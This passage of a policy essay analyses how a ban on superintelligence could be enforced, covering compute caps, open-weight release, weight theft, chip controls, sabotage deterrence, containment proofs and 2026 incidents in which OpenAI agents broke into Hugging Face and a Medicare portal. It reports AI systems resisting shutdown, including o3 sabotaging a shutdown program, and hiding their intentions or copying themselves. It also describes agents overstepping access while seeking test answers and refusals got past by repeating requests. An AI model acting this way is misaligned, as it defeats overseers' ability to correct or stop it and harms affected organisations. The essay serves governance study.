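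S. 2938 does not apply because the runs are too small and no model leaves the company. Larger runs would not be covered either, as long as the company kept its models to itself. The objection mostly does not apply to the draft agreement or the Sanders-Casar pause, since both take effect before a dangerous model exists and neither requires anyone to measure a model's intelligence. After the pause, the objection would apply to the Sanders-Casar bill unless the department refused charters to risky projects and the ban on precursors clearly included automated research.

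The result changes if the company already has the January model when the law takes effect. It can no longer legally train a successor with 5 × 10^25 operations, but it can use the model to find algorithms that produce the same successor with fewer than 10^25. That fivefold gain in efficiency would take about 18 months if efficiency tripled every year, and less than six months in the fastest case considered earlier, with r at 2 and a first doubling in three months.

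Under the draft treaty's lower cap, a company would need a fiftyfold gain, which would take about three and a half years at the ordinary rate but nine months in the fast case. In the fast case, the treaty's limit on computation would give authorities no more time than the nine months the response took in the earlier example. The treaty would have to stop the research itself, inside a company that already had the model and the chips.

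## How copies of near-threshold models weaken a later ban

Inspectors can visit a company that holds a dangerous model, but if the company has published the weights or a thief has copied them, inspectors don't know who else to visit. This problem is most serious for near-threshold models, which are just below a ban's trigger and might pass it with modest further work. Other people could continue that work after the original developer stopped to comply with the ban.

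### Why nobody can recall published weights

According to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights fit in a 744-gigabyte file, which takes about an hour and 40 minutes to download at one gigabit a second. Anyone who has the file can pass it on, on a hard disk if necessary. A court could order a website to delete its copy but would have little chance of finding the others.

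A company that keeps its weights private can monitor customers, block some of them, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis. The developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, staff got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

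Supporters of open release accept that it is irreversible. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other organisations, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Supporters and critics disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk.

### How a holder can improve an old model

The cheapest way to improve a copied model is fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on chosen examples. Some techniques adjust only a small set of added numbers and leave the original weights unchanged, so a user can adapt a model to a specialised task in hours on a single high-end chip. Anyone with a copy can also add tools or let the model reason for longer, as with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The developer of a public model cannot prevent these improvements.

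Another method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to reproduce its answers. This saves computation because the stronger model has already learned to produce good answers. Dario Amodei argues in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that distillation cannot give China abilities equal to America's, but can bring its best models to within a few months of the American frontier.

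A follower can train a comparable model with much less computation, according to figures from Epoch AI. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a ninth to a twelfth of what OpenAI probably used for GPT-5, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, progress over those months would account for less than a twofold saving. Distillation may explain some of the rest. Kimi K2.5 also used fewer than the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders-Casar pause would apply, unless the law counted the computation used to train any model it had learned from.

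Distillation spreads abilities more than it creates them, so it would probably not carry a model past the trigger unless a stronger model remained available to copy. But a published near-threshold model could help any number of developers reach its level, because nobody can cut off their access the way a company can cut off customers it suspects of distilling its model.

### How far open models are behind

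Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called it the most capable American open-weight model to date, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). The model's main rivals include Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen models and Z.ai's GLM series. The French company Mistral has released the trillion-parameter Large 4, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes two more American models.

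Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the skill and on what counts as catching up. For its general estimate, Epoch took the best open model on each day from January to May 2026 and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, but it rises to six if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. The average gap was eight index points, which takes about seven months to close at 14 points a year.

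AISI found that on short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched those released almost seven months earlier. The institute warns that its results cannot support conclusions about other abilities. The results also don't show whether open models will reproduce the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

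Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent results, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on Artificial Analysis's index.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General ability, yaroslavvb | June | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | July | 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
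| Furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI | September | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

Epoch warns that its general estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Companies with closed models also do not always release their best ones. Amodei's estimate is longer. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of major Chinese ones.

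If AISI's range applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, open-weight models with comparable hacking skills would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is extrapolated from two open models, and the next one, Kimi K3, was further behind. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in tests by AISI and its American counterpart but was still a long way behind the leading American models. It suggests distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their outputs would have fewer good examples of hacking to learn from.

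### What the lag means for a ban

Suppose a ban takes effect when the best closed model reaches some level, and legislators restrict publication only from then on. If those restrictions take nine months to enforce, as in the earlier hypothetical example, somebody will publish comparable weights after four to seven months. If publication stops at once, comparable weights never become public, but weights from four to seven months behind the trigger already are. In general,

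*months by which public weights fall short of the trigger = lag − months from trigger to end of publication.*

The table gives the position when publication ends, with the distance in index points at 14 points a year.

| Publication ends | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months after the trigger | 5.8 points above it | 2.3 points above it | 3.5 points below it |
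| At the trigger | 4.7 points below it | 8.2 points below it | 14 points below it |
| 9 months before the trigger | 15 points below it | 19 points below it | 25 points below it |

An earlier limit on publication and a longer lag therefore help in the same way. With a lag of 12 months, even a slow response would keep weights at the trigger level private. With a lag of four months, legislators would have to end publication five months earlier than in the slow response just to keep public weights from passing the trigger, and earlier still to leave a margin for later improvements.

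These figures assume that the lag is constant, closed models improve steadily until publication ends, nobody steals weights, and the trigger is a released model. If a model still in internal use could trigger the ban, the trigger would come earlier and public weights would take longer to catch up. With Astra, this would have added at least a month to the catch-up time.

They also assume that every country enforces the limit, which is the weakest assumption because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models. If American companies stopped at the trigger and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies might publish comparable weights four to seven months later, and their next generation could go further. Their progress might slow near the trigger if they have relied on distilling American models, which would no longer be improving.

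The lag could also grow if closed companies automated their research and open developers did not. If models improved by 28 points a year, a seven-month lag would be a gap of 16 points. Automation only at closed companies would make published models less of a threat to a ban and the closed companies more of one.

### Theft

A thief could get a model without waiting for the lag to pass. Someone who copied it on the day it reached the trigger would have what the ban was meant to control, perhaps before its developer had finished testing it. The developer might not notice the theft for months, which would add to the detection time. But a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, so theft might add only one holder, while publication adds thousands.

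In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a widely used analysis of weight theft. It identifies 38 distinct ways to steal a company's model weights and describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states.

Anthropic does not appear to regard the problem as solved. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states, and recommends that developers protect them against insiders as well. Amodei gave alignment and the need to protect weights from theft as the two main reasons for delaying Anthropic's next main training run by six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has set up restricted computing environments for its most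 sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

Because model files are large, defenders can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that store them. At a limit of one megabit a second, a thief would need 69 days to send out a complete copy of a model the size of GLM-5. Such a limit would suit an unreleased model better than one that answers millions of customers. It would not stop an employee with physical access to the disks, or a model that had learned to disable the limit.

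### Whether controls on chips still work

Chip controls cannot prevent people from running one copy of last year's model, because no government is likely to license desktop computers. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI systems within a year or less. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two Mac Studios, which are desktop computers, and the smaller Muse Glimmer needs only one graphics card. This weakens the objection that copied weights would not ruin a ban because they are useless without chips.

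One copy of a model is enough for some kinds of harm. AISI estimates that a long attempt to break into its simulated company network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it tested. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Automating AI research requires far more. The 16 chips that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could run about six copies at human speed, given the earlier assumptions about H100s and Aguirre's lowest estimate of what a model like the original GPT-4 needs. A company with 100,000 chips could run 40,000. If efficiency tripled every year, the 16 chips could run about 500 copies after four years, equivalent to a sizable research department but still a small one compared with the company's.

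A similar calculation tests the claim that any real advance needs another large training run. Closing Epoch's eight-point gap takes about 3.4 times as much effective compute, by Cunningham and colleagues' rough conversion. An open model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore need another 1.2 × 10^25. Sixteen H100s together perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so this would take them 60 years. It would take just under four years if efficiency tripled every year and the owner could adopt each improvement. The estimate assumes that all training is equally productive, but well-chosen post-training could be much faster for particular skills such as mathematics.

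Controls on chips and data centres apply to everyone, whether they trained, downloaded or stole their model. Faster chips would not weaken a threshold fixed in H100 equivalents, although cheaper computing power would let more people reach it. Chip controls could therefore delay a rogue superintelligence project by some years after weights had spread, and by longer if the ban also slowed research on algorithms. They offer much less protection against a single cyberattack.

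Export controls by one country are weaker than a treaty. Amodei relies on them because China makes few advanced chips. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he supports three American export-control bills, including one to more closely track Nvidia chips sold abroad. But according to aicentral, Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If Chinese chip production grows, keeping Chinese developers below a limit will depend increasingly on China's own government.

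### The case for open release and where a limit would fall

A ban would sacrifice some of the benefits of open release. Nvidia's letter argues that open release lets universities and small companies build on advanced models, keeps customers from depending on one supplier, and allows many researchers to look for flaws. AISI agrees that some safety research requires access to weights. Inspectors could also test a published model as thoroughly as they liked without asking its developer.

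Open models can also help defenders. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, answers that hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Amodei similarly worries that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

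The incident at Hugging Face is good evidence that defenders sometimes need models without tight restrictions, though access for vetted defenders might have met that need. Vetting does less to answer Mark Zuckerberg's objection. He thinks there is something "inherently problematic" about the idea that safety requires an extreme concentration of power, and a ban on publication would leave the strongest permitted models with a few companies and governments.

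The letter opposes prohibiting open weights and favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Under that approach, a limit might come only after a model had caused damage, when its weights could no longer be recalled. Amodei also opposes a blanket ban on open weights, but wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. A model that failed them would presumably stay private. He accepts that the tests would have to apply worldwide, including in China. According to The Next Web, the current voluntary American tests do not cover open models.

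Meta already has an informal limit on the models it publishes. Wang says the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, so it publishes models somewhat below its best. But this limit rises with every new generation of models.

For a superintelligence ban to last, the publication limit would have to be below the ban's trigger by at least as much capability as people with copies could later add to a model. If the trigger were the level of today's best closed model and they could add eight points, the limit would be about the level of today's best open models, based on the average gap Epoch measured in the spring. Developers would then immediately have to stop publishing anything more capable.

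## Whether a ban can be enforced once a superintelligence exists

If earlier restrictions fail and somebody builds a superintelligence, a ban is still useful as long as authorities can get the system switched off. Court orders, fines and prison sentences work on people and the companies they run, but not on a computer program. Enforcement therefore depends on whether the developer still controls the system and, if so, whether the developer obeys the law.

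### A developer that obeys

If the developer controls the system and obeys the law, a ban can be enforced like any other law. Officials order the executives to shut the system down, and the executives instruct their engineers. OpenAI's Control Room suggests that the technical part could take less than a minute. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, officials could then have the system destroyed. Even the nine-month response in the earlier example might be fast enough if the developer kept the system contained throughout.

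To obey the ban, the company would have to give up what might be the most valuable product in history. The government might not want the system destroyed either. If officials seized it and used it in a ministry, the ban would have changed who owned the superintelligence without removing the danger.

The developer might also be wrong to think it was in control of the system. A system hiding its intentions could follow every instruction for months, and inspectors who can't rely on a model's written reasoning would have trouble telling it apart from a really obedient one.

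### A developer that refuses

A government is normally far stronger than a company. Police can enter a data centre, and the electricity supplier can disconnect it. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a superintelligence could reverse this relationship by giving its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for world domination. A company with such a lead could ignore a court. As Brundage summarises Bostrom's argument in a review of the book, one AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale.

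According to a summary of *Superintelligence*, a lead of months might be enough to give one AI project a decisive advantage over its rivals. That depends largely on r, which measures how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI research. Suppose two companies start the same ten doublings of software capability three months apart, and the first doubling takes three months. When the leader finishes, it is only twice as capable as its rival if r = 1, but roughly 100 times as capable if r = 2, because the later doublings come so quickly. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger if progress accelerates.

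A hundredfold lead in software doesn't bring an equal lead in physical power. A superintelligence might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but somebody would have to obtain the materials, build a factory and test the result. Until then, the superintelligence's owner would depend on equipment a government could seize. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

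Cyberattacks are an exception because they need no factory. A company with a superintelligence might threaten to shut down hospitals or power stations if the police approached, and a government would have to take the threat seriously. The company might not use its advantage, just as the United States did not use its atomic bombs to take over the world when it was the only country that had them, from 1945 to 1949, but enforcing the ban would then depend on the company's restraint.

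### Deterrence by sabotage

A national ban cannot be enforced against a developer in another country whose government protects it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, proposed that governments deter each other by threatening sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would disable the rival's project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement that may arise by default, and lists possible steps from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. The threat alone might persuade countries to avoid provocative projects.

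The name alludes to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM countries threaten to stop a rival's project before it is completed, rather than to retaliate after an attack. They have to act that early because, as Hendrycks and Khoja warn, a country that alone possessed a superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence. Their suggested red line is a precursor capability, fully autonomous AI research and development. Sabotage could therefore help to enforce a ban with an early trigger, but it could hardly help to enforce one that takes effect only at superintelligence.

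Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A government that gives in loses its AI project, and a government that carries on and suffers sabotage also loses its AI project, so it might as well carry on. In a simple model, the threat works only if

*chance that sabotage succeeds × extra penalty > chance that it fails × value of winning.*

The extra penalty is whatever the government would lose beyond the project itself. If sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, the penalty must exceed a ninth of the prize. If it succeeds half the time, the penalty must exceed the whole prize, which is hard to arrange when the prize is world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined rival would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

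A government also has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can watch chips and data centres but may miss a new algorithm. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it surprised them. Arnold also gives a hypothetical example of the opposite mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and takes it for a race to superintelligence.

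False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large computing projects are dangerous, and an intelligence service identifies 90% of these but also suspects 5% of the harmless ones. It will raise 67 alarms, of which 49 are false. Acting on each alarm could start a war over a harmless project, but waiting for better evidence could let a dangerous one finish. Arnold adds that each country might strike early because it expected the other to do so.

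David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, objects that autonomous AI research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. That describes the published estimates fairly, but if it took only months, rivals would have little time to give the gradual warnings Hendrycks and Khoja recommend before resorting to sabotage.

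Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists two more weaknesses of MAIM, unclear red lines and the difficulty of identifying a saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. They also think deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity, since American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They concede that "AGI" would be too vague a red line. They aim to delay superintelligence for some years while governments set up inspections, so even a successful MAIM would be temporary.

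### A system that nobody controls

In the third case, the developer wants to obey the law but the system no longer does what it is told. According to a summary of *Superintelligence*, such a system would resist attempts to turn it off. Nearly any goal, from proving a theorem to making money, is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a capable planner would treat a shutdown as an obstacle even without a survival instinct. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown program to finish some mathematics problems. A more capable system could take precautions long before anyone tried to switch it off, for example by copying itself elsewhere or by behaving well enough to avoid suspicion.

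The argument assumes that the system pursues long-term goals. Developers might build a superintelligence without such goals, or one that accepts correction. But lawmakers cannot count on this, because in the case considered here, control has already failed.

Authorities could still give orders to the people the system depended on, such as the technicians who replace its broken chips, the companies that supply its electricity, and the operators who run its network connections. If it ran in one known data centre and had not persuaded or paid anyone to help it, disconnecting that building would probably stop it. Doing so could also disrupt hospitals and banks if their services ran in the same building.

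A ban would be much harder to enforce if the superintelligence's weights had been copied. If copies were running in 100 places and authorities had a 99% chance of finding and stopping each one, independently of the rest, they would stop all of them only 37% of the time. With 500 copies, the chance would be under 1%. A superintelligence might need so many chips that few places could run it, and controls on large data centres would then still help.

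### What the containment proof rules out

A mathematical argument seems to make enforcement hopeless. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no procedure can always determine whether a superintelligence will harm people. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

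The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm checker. Given any program and its input, it always correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any other program, T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and is harmless if T runs forever.
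4. The harm checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no perfect harm checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input. Guaranteeing its safety would require a checker that cannot exist. They also apply a related result, Rice's theorem, to the question of whether a program is superintelligent, and conclude that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived.

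The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. CSER, a University of Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, points out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to understand particular programs, not every possible program. For example, a program that prints one sentence and stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

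Alfonseca and colleagues accept that the halting problem does not prevent people from predicting whether some programs will stop, and that approximate checks could leave an arbitrarily small chance of error. They doubt that the methods engineers use to verify simpler software would work for a superintelligence, which would take in information from the whole world. Their doubt seems reasonable for today's AI, since nobody wrote or fully understands a model's weights. But this is a practical difficulty that better methods might reduce, and the proof does not show otherwise.

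The paper's definition of containment is also stricter than a ban would need. It requires allowing every harmless action and preventing every harmful one, which means predicting each time whether the system would do harm. Officials can cut the power to a forbidden system without making that prediction.

Rice's theorem does not prevent a law from having a workable trigger. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that no general procedure can verify an AI's safety, but notes that it applies only to what a program does. Properties of the program's description, such as its length, remain decidable. Training compute is also outside the theorem's scope because it is a fact about how developers made the model, so the theorem is no obstacle to a compute cap.

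Complete isolation would avoid the need for a harm checker but would make the system useless. Once people start asking it questions, it has a way to influence them. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by Yudkowsky as evidence that an AI able only to answer questions might persuade people to let it out. They also cite a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to limit the AI to yes or no answers.

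### Response times in two incidents

Two incidents in 2026 show how long people can take to notice and stop AI systems that have entered computers they should not have. In both, OpenAI agents got into other organisations' computers while the company was training or testing them.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 11 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
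| OpenAI learns what its agents did | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI contacts the victim about the breach | 20 July | 10 September |
| Victim cuts access or takes the system offline | 13 July | 15 September |

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the dates when the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems and when they lost access. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face took two days to end the attack after detecting it. Hugging Face ended the attack without knowing whose agents they were.

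Finding somebody the law could hold responsible took longer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, and realised that its own agents were responsible.

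An earlier warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity caused an outage on one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI repaired the flaw they had used, but a week later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

The response in the Medicare case was much slower. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and the agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from government emails. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and testing runs, but took another 29 days to email the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there first saw the email a day and a half later. They took the portal offline within six days of the email, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach four days after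 that.

OpenAI told the Australian government nothing for the first 83 of the 88 days between the break-in and the closure of the portal. That delay is longer than the two months allowed for detection in the earlier example. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first.

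In the fastest case considered earlier (r = 2), the last six of ten doublings take about 68 days. If AI research had been accelerating at that rate, a superintelligence could have appeared between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack, which is most of the time the last two doublings would have taken.

The agents were far from superintelligent, so these delays cannot show how long it would take to stop a superintelligence. They were also not trying to survive or seize power. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test, and that an employee who helped investigate the attack thought they had been fairly cautious. Hugging Face's success in removing them is therefore weak evidence that anyone could remove a superintelligence that was trying to stay.

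Authorities might also respond faster in a real emergency than they did to the Medicare breach. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australian officials rated the breach's impact as low and that the deputy prime minister called it "relatively minor". But in that case nobody had to decide whether a superintelligence existed, and closing an old statistics website was easy compared with shutting down a company's most valuable model against its will.

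Such figures cover only incidents that somebody discovers. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar cases and had notified over 100 organisations.

Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one. If such a law had been in force in June and had required immediate reporting, it could have removed the 29-day wait before the email, but it would not have shortened the up to 54 days in which OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

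## What chemical and nuclear controls teach about restricting precursors

Governments that waited for a finished nuclear bomb or nerve gas shell would also have little time to respond, so two treaties cover the ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes companies report chemicals that could become weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires countries that have promised not to build a bomb to let inspectors check their uranium and plutonium.

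### A general ban and three lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Countries may keep toxic chemicals and their precursors only for permitted purposes, which include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons, according to the text published by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical intended for a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, even if the convention does not name it. An army that invented a new nerve agent would therefore break the ban immediately.

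Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is for, so the convention adds three lists, called schedules, which determine what companies must report and which factories inspectors may visit. According to the convention's text, as reproduced by the Parliament of Canada, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Its *Controlled Chemicals* describes rules that are strictest for dangerous chemicals with few peaceful uses. The inspection thresholds below come from NACWC, which notes that they are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The 30-tonne figure for Schedule 3 comes from *Schedule 3 products*, published by the government of Wallonie, a Belgian region.

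| Category | Examples | Factory must declare above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Ricin, saxitoxin | Licence required, with a limit of 1 tonne for the whole country | Strictest checks |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Triethanolamine, phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
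| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Triethanolamine is used in shampoo and household cleaners, but it is also a precursor of nitrogen mustard, a chemical weapon. A factory that makes 25 tonnes a year has nothing to declare, while one that makes 50 tonnes must file a declaration every year. Above 200 tonnes, inspectors may visit. The factory can supply shampoo makers whatever its size, but if its manager knowingly sells even one barrel to someone making nitrogen mustard, the general ban applies. Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, has fewer civilian uses, so inspections begin at 10 tonnes rather than 200.

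The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals change slowly. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), member states first amended them in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect, when they added three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1. The change followed the poisoning of a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The convention's general ban on chemical weapons already covered Novichok. A list of AI precursors would go out of date much sooner, which is a good reason to combine it with a general prohibition.

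However, a general prohibition on superintelligence could not depend on purpose in the same way. A chemical becomes a weapon because somebody intends to hurt people with it, but an AI system might escape control even if its developer wanted only to cure diseases. A test of purpose would let that developer continue. The convention's method therefore suits misuse, such as designing viruses or attacking computers, better than loss of control.

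### An inspection schedule based on the time to build a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use their nuclear material peacefully. It bases its inspections on how much material a bomb requires and how quickly a country could turn that material into a bomb.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, the threshold is measured in kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the isotope, and 75 kg in uranium below that level.

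The IAEA also estimates the conversion time, which a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months |

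These estimates assume that the country has already built the necessary factories and tested the other parts of the bomb, and they leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's principle that detection should take about as long as conversion. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors therefore typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

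This inspection schedule applies the timing condition, but only to detection. After the IAEA reports a serious problem to the United Nations, governments still have to decide what to do. Even detection might come too late for the most dangerous materials, since a month between visits is longer than the ten days or three weeks in the table. The agency reduces this risk with random inspections and remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

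Inspectors do not have to measure everything. Suppose a country removes a little uranium from ten of its 100 containers. Inspectors who carefully measure 20 containers chosen at random have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. Baker reports that the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive materials.

The IAEA's thresholds depend partly on its budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Some critics whom Baker cites think a bomb needs only a half to an eighth of the official quantities. If the IAEA adopted the 4 kg figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of funds, with about $150 million for verification in 2022. A regulator with a small budget might similarly set an AI threshold according to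 how many inspections it could afford.

### Why enrichment is mostly finished long before weapons grade

Weapons designers usually want uranium enriched to about 90%. Centrifuges divide uranium into an enriched product and waste, known as tails, that contains less uranium-235 than the original feed. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

*work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed).*

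The amounts are in kilograms, and V depends on x, the share of uranium-235:

*V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x).*

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as either one becomes purer. To make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 from natural uranium, leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails, a plant needs 218.2 kg of feed and discards 217.2 kg as tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the formula gives about 193 separative work units.

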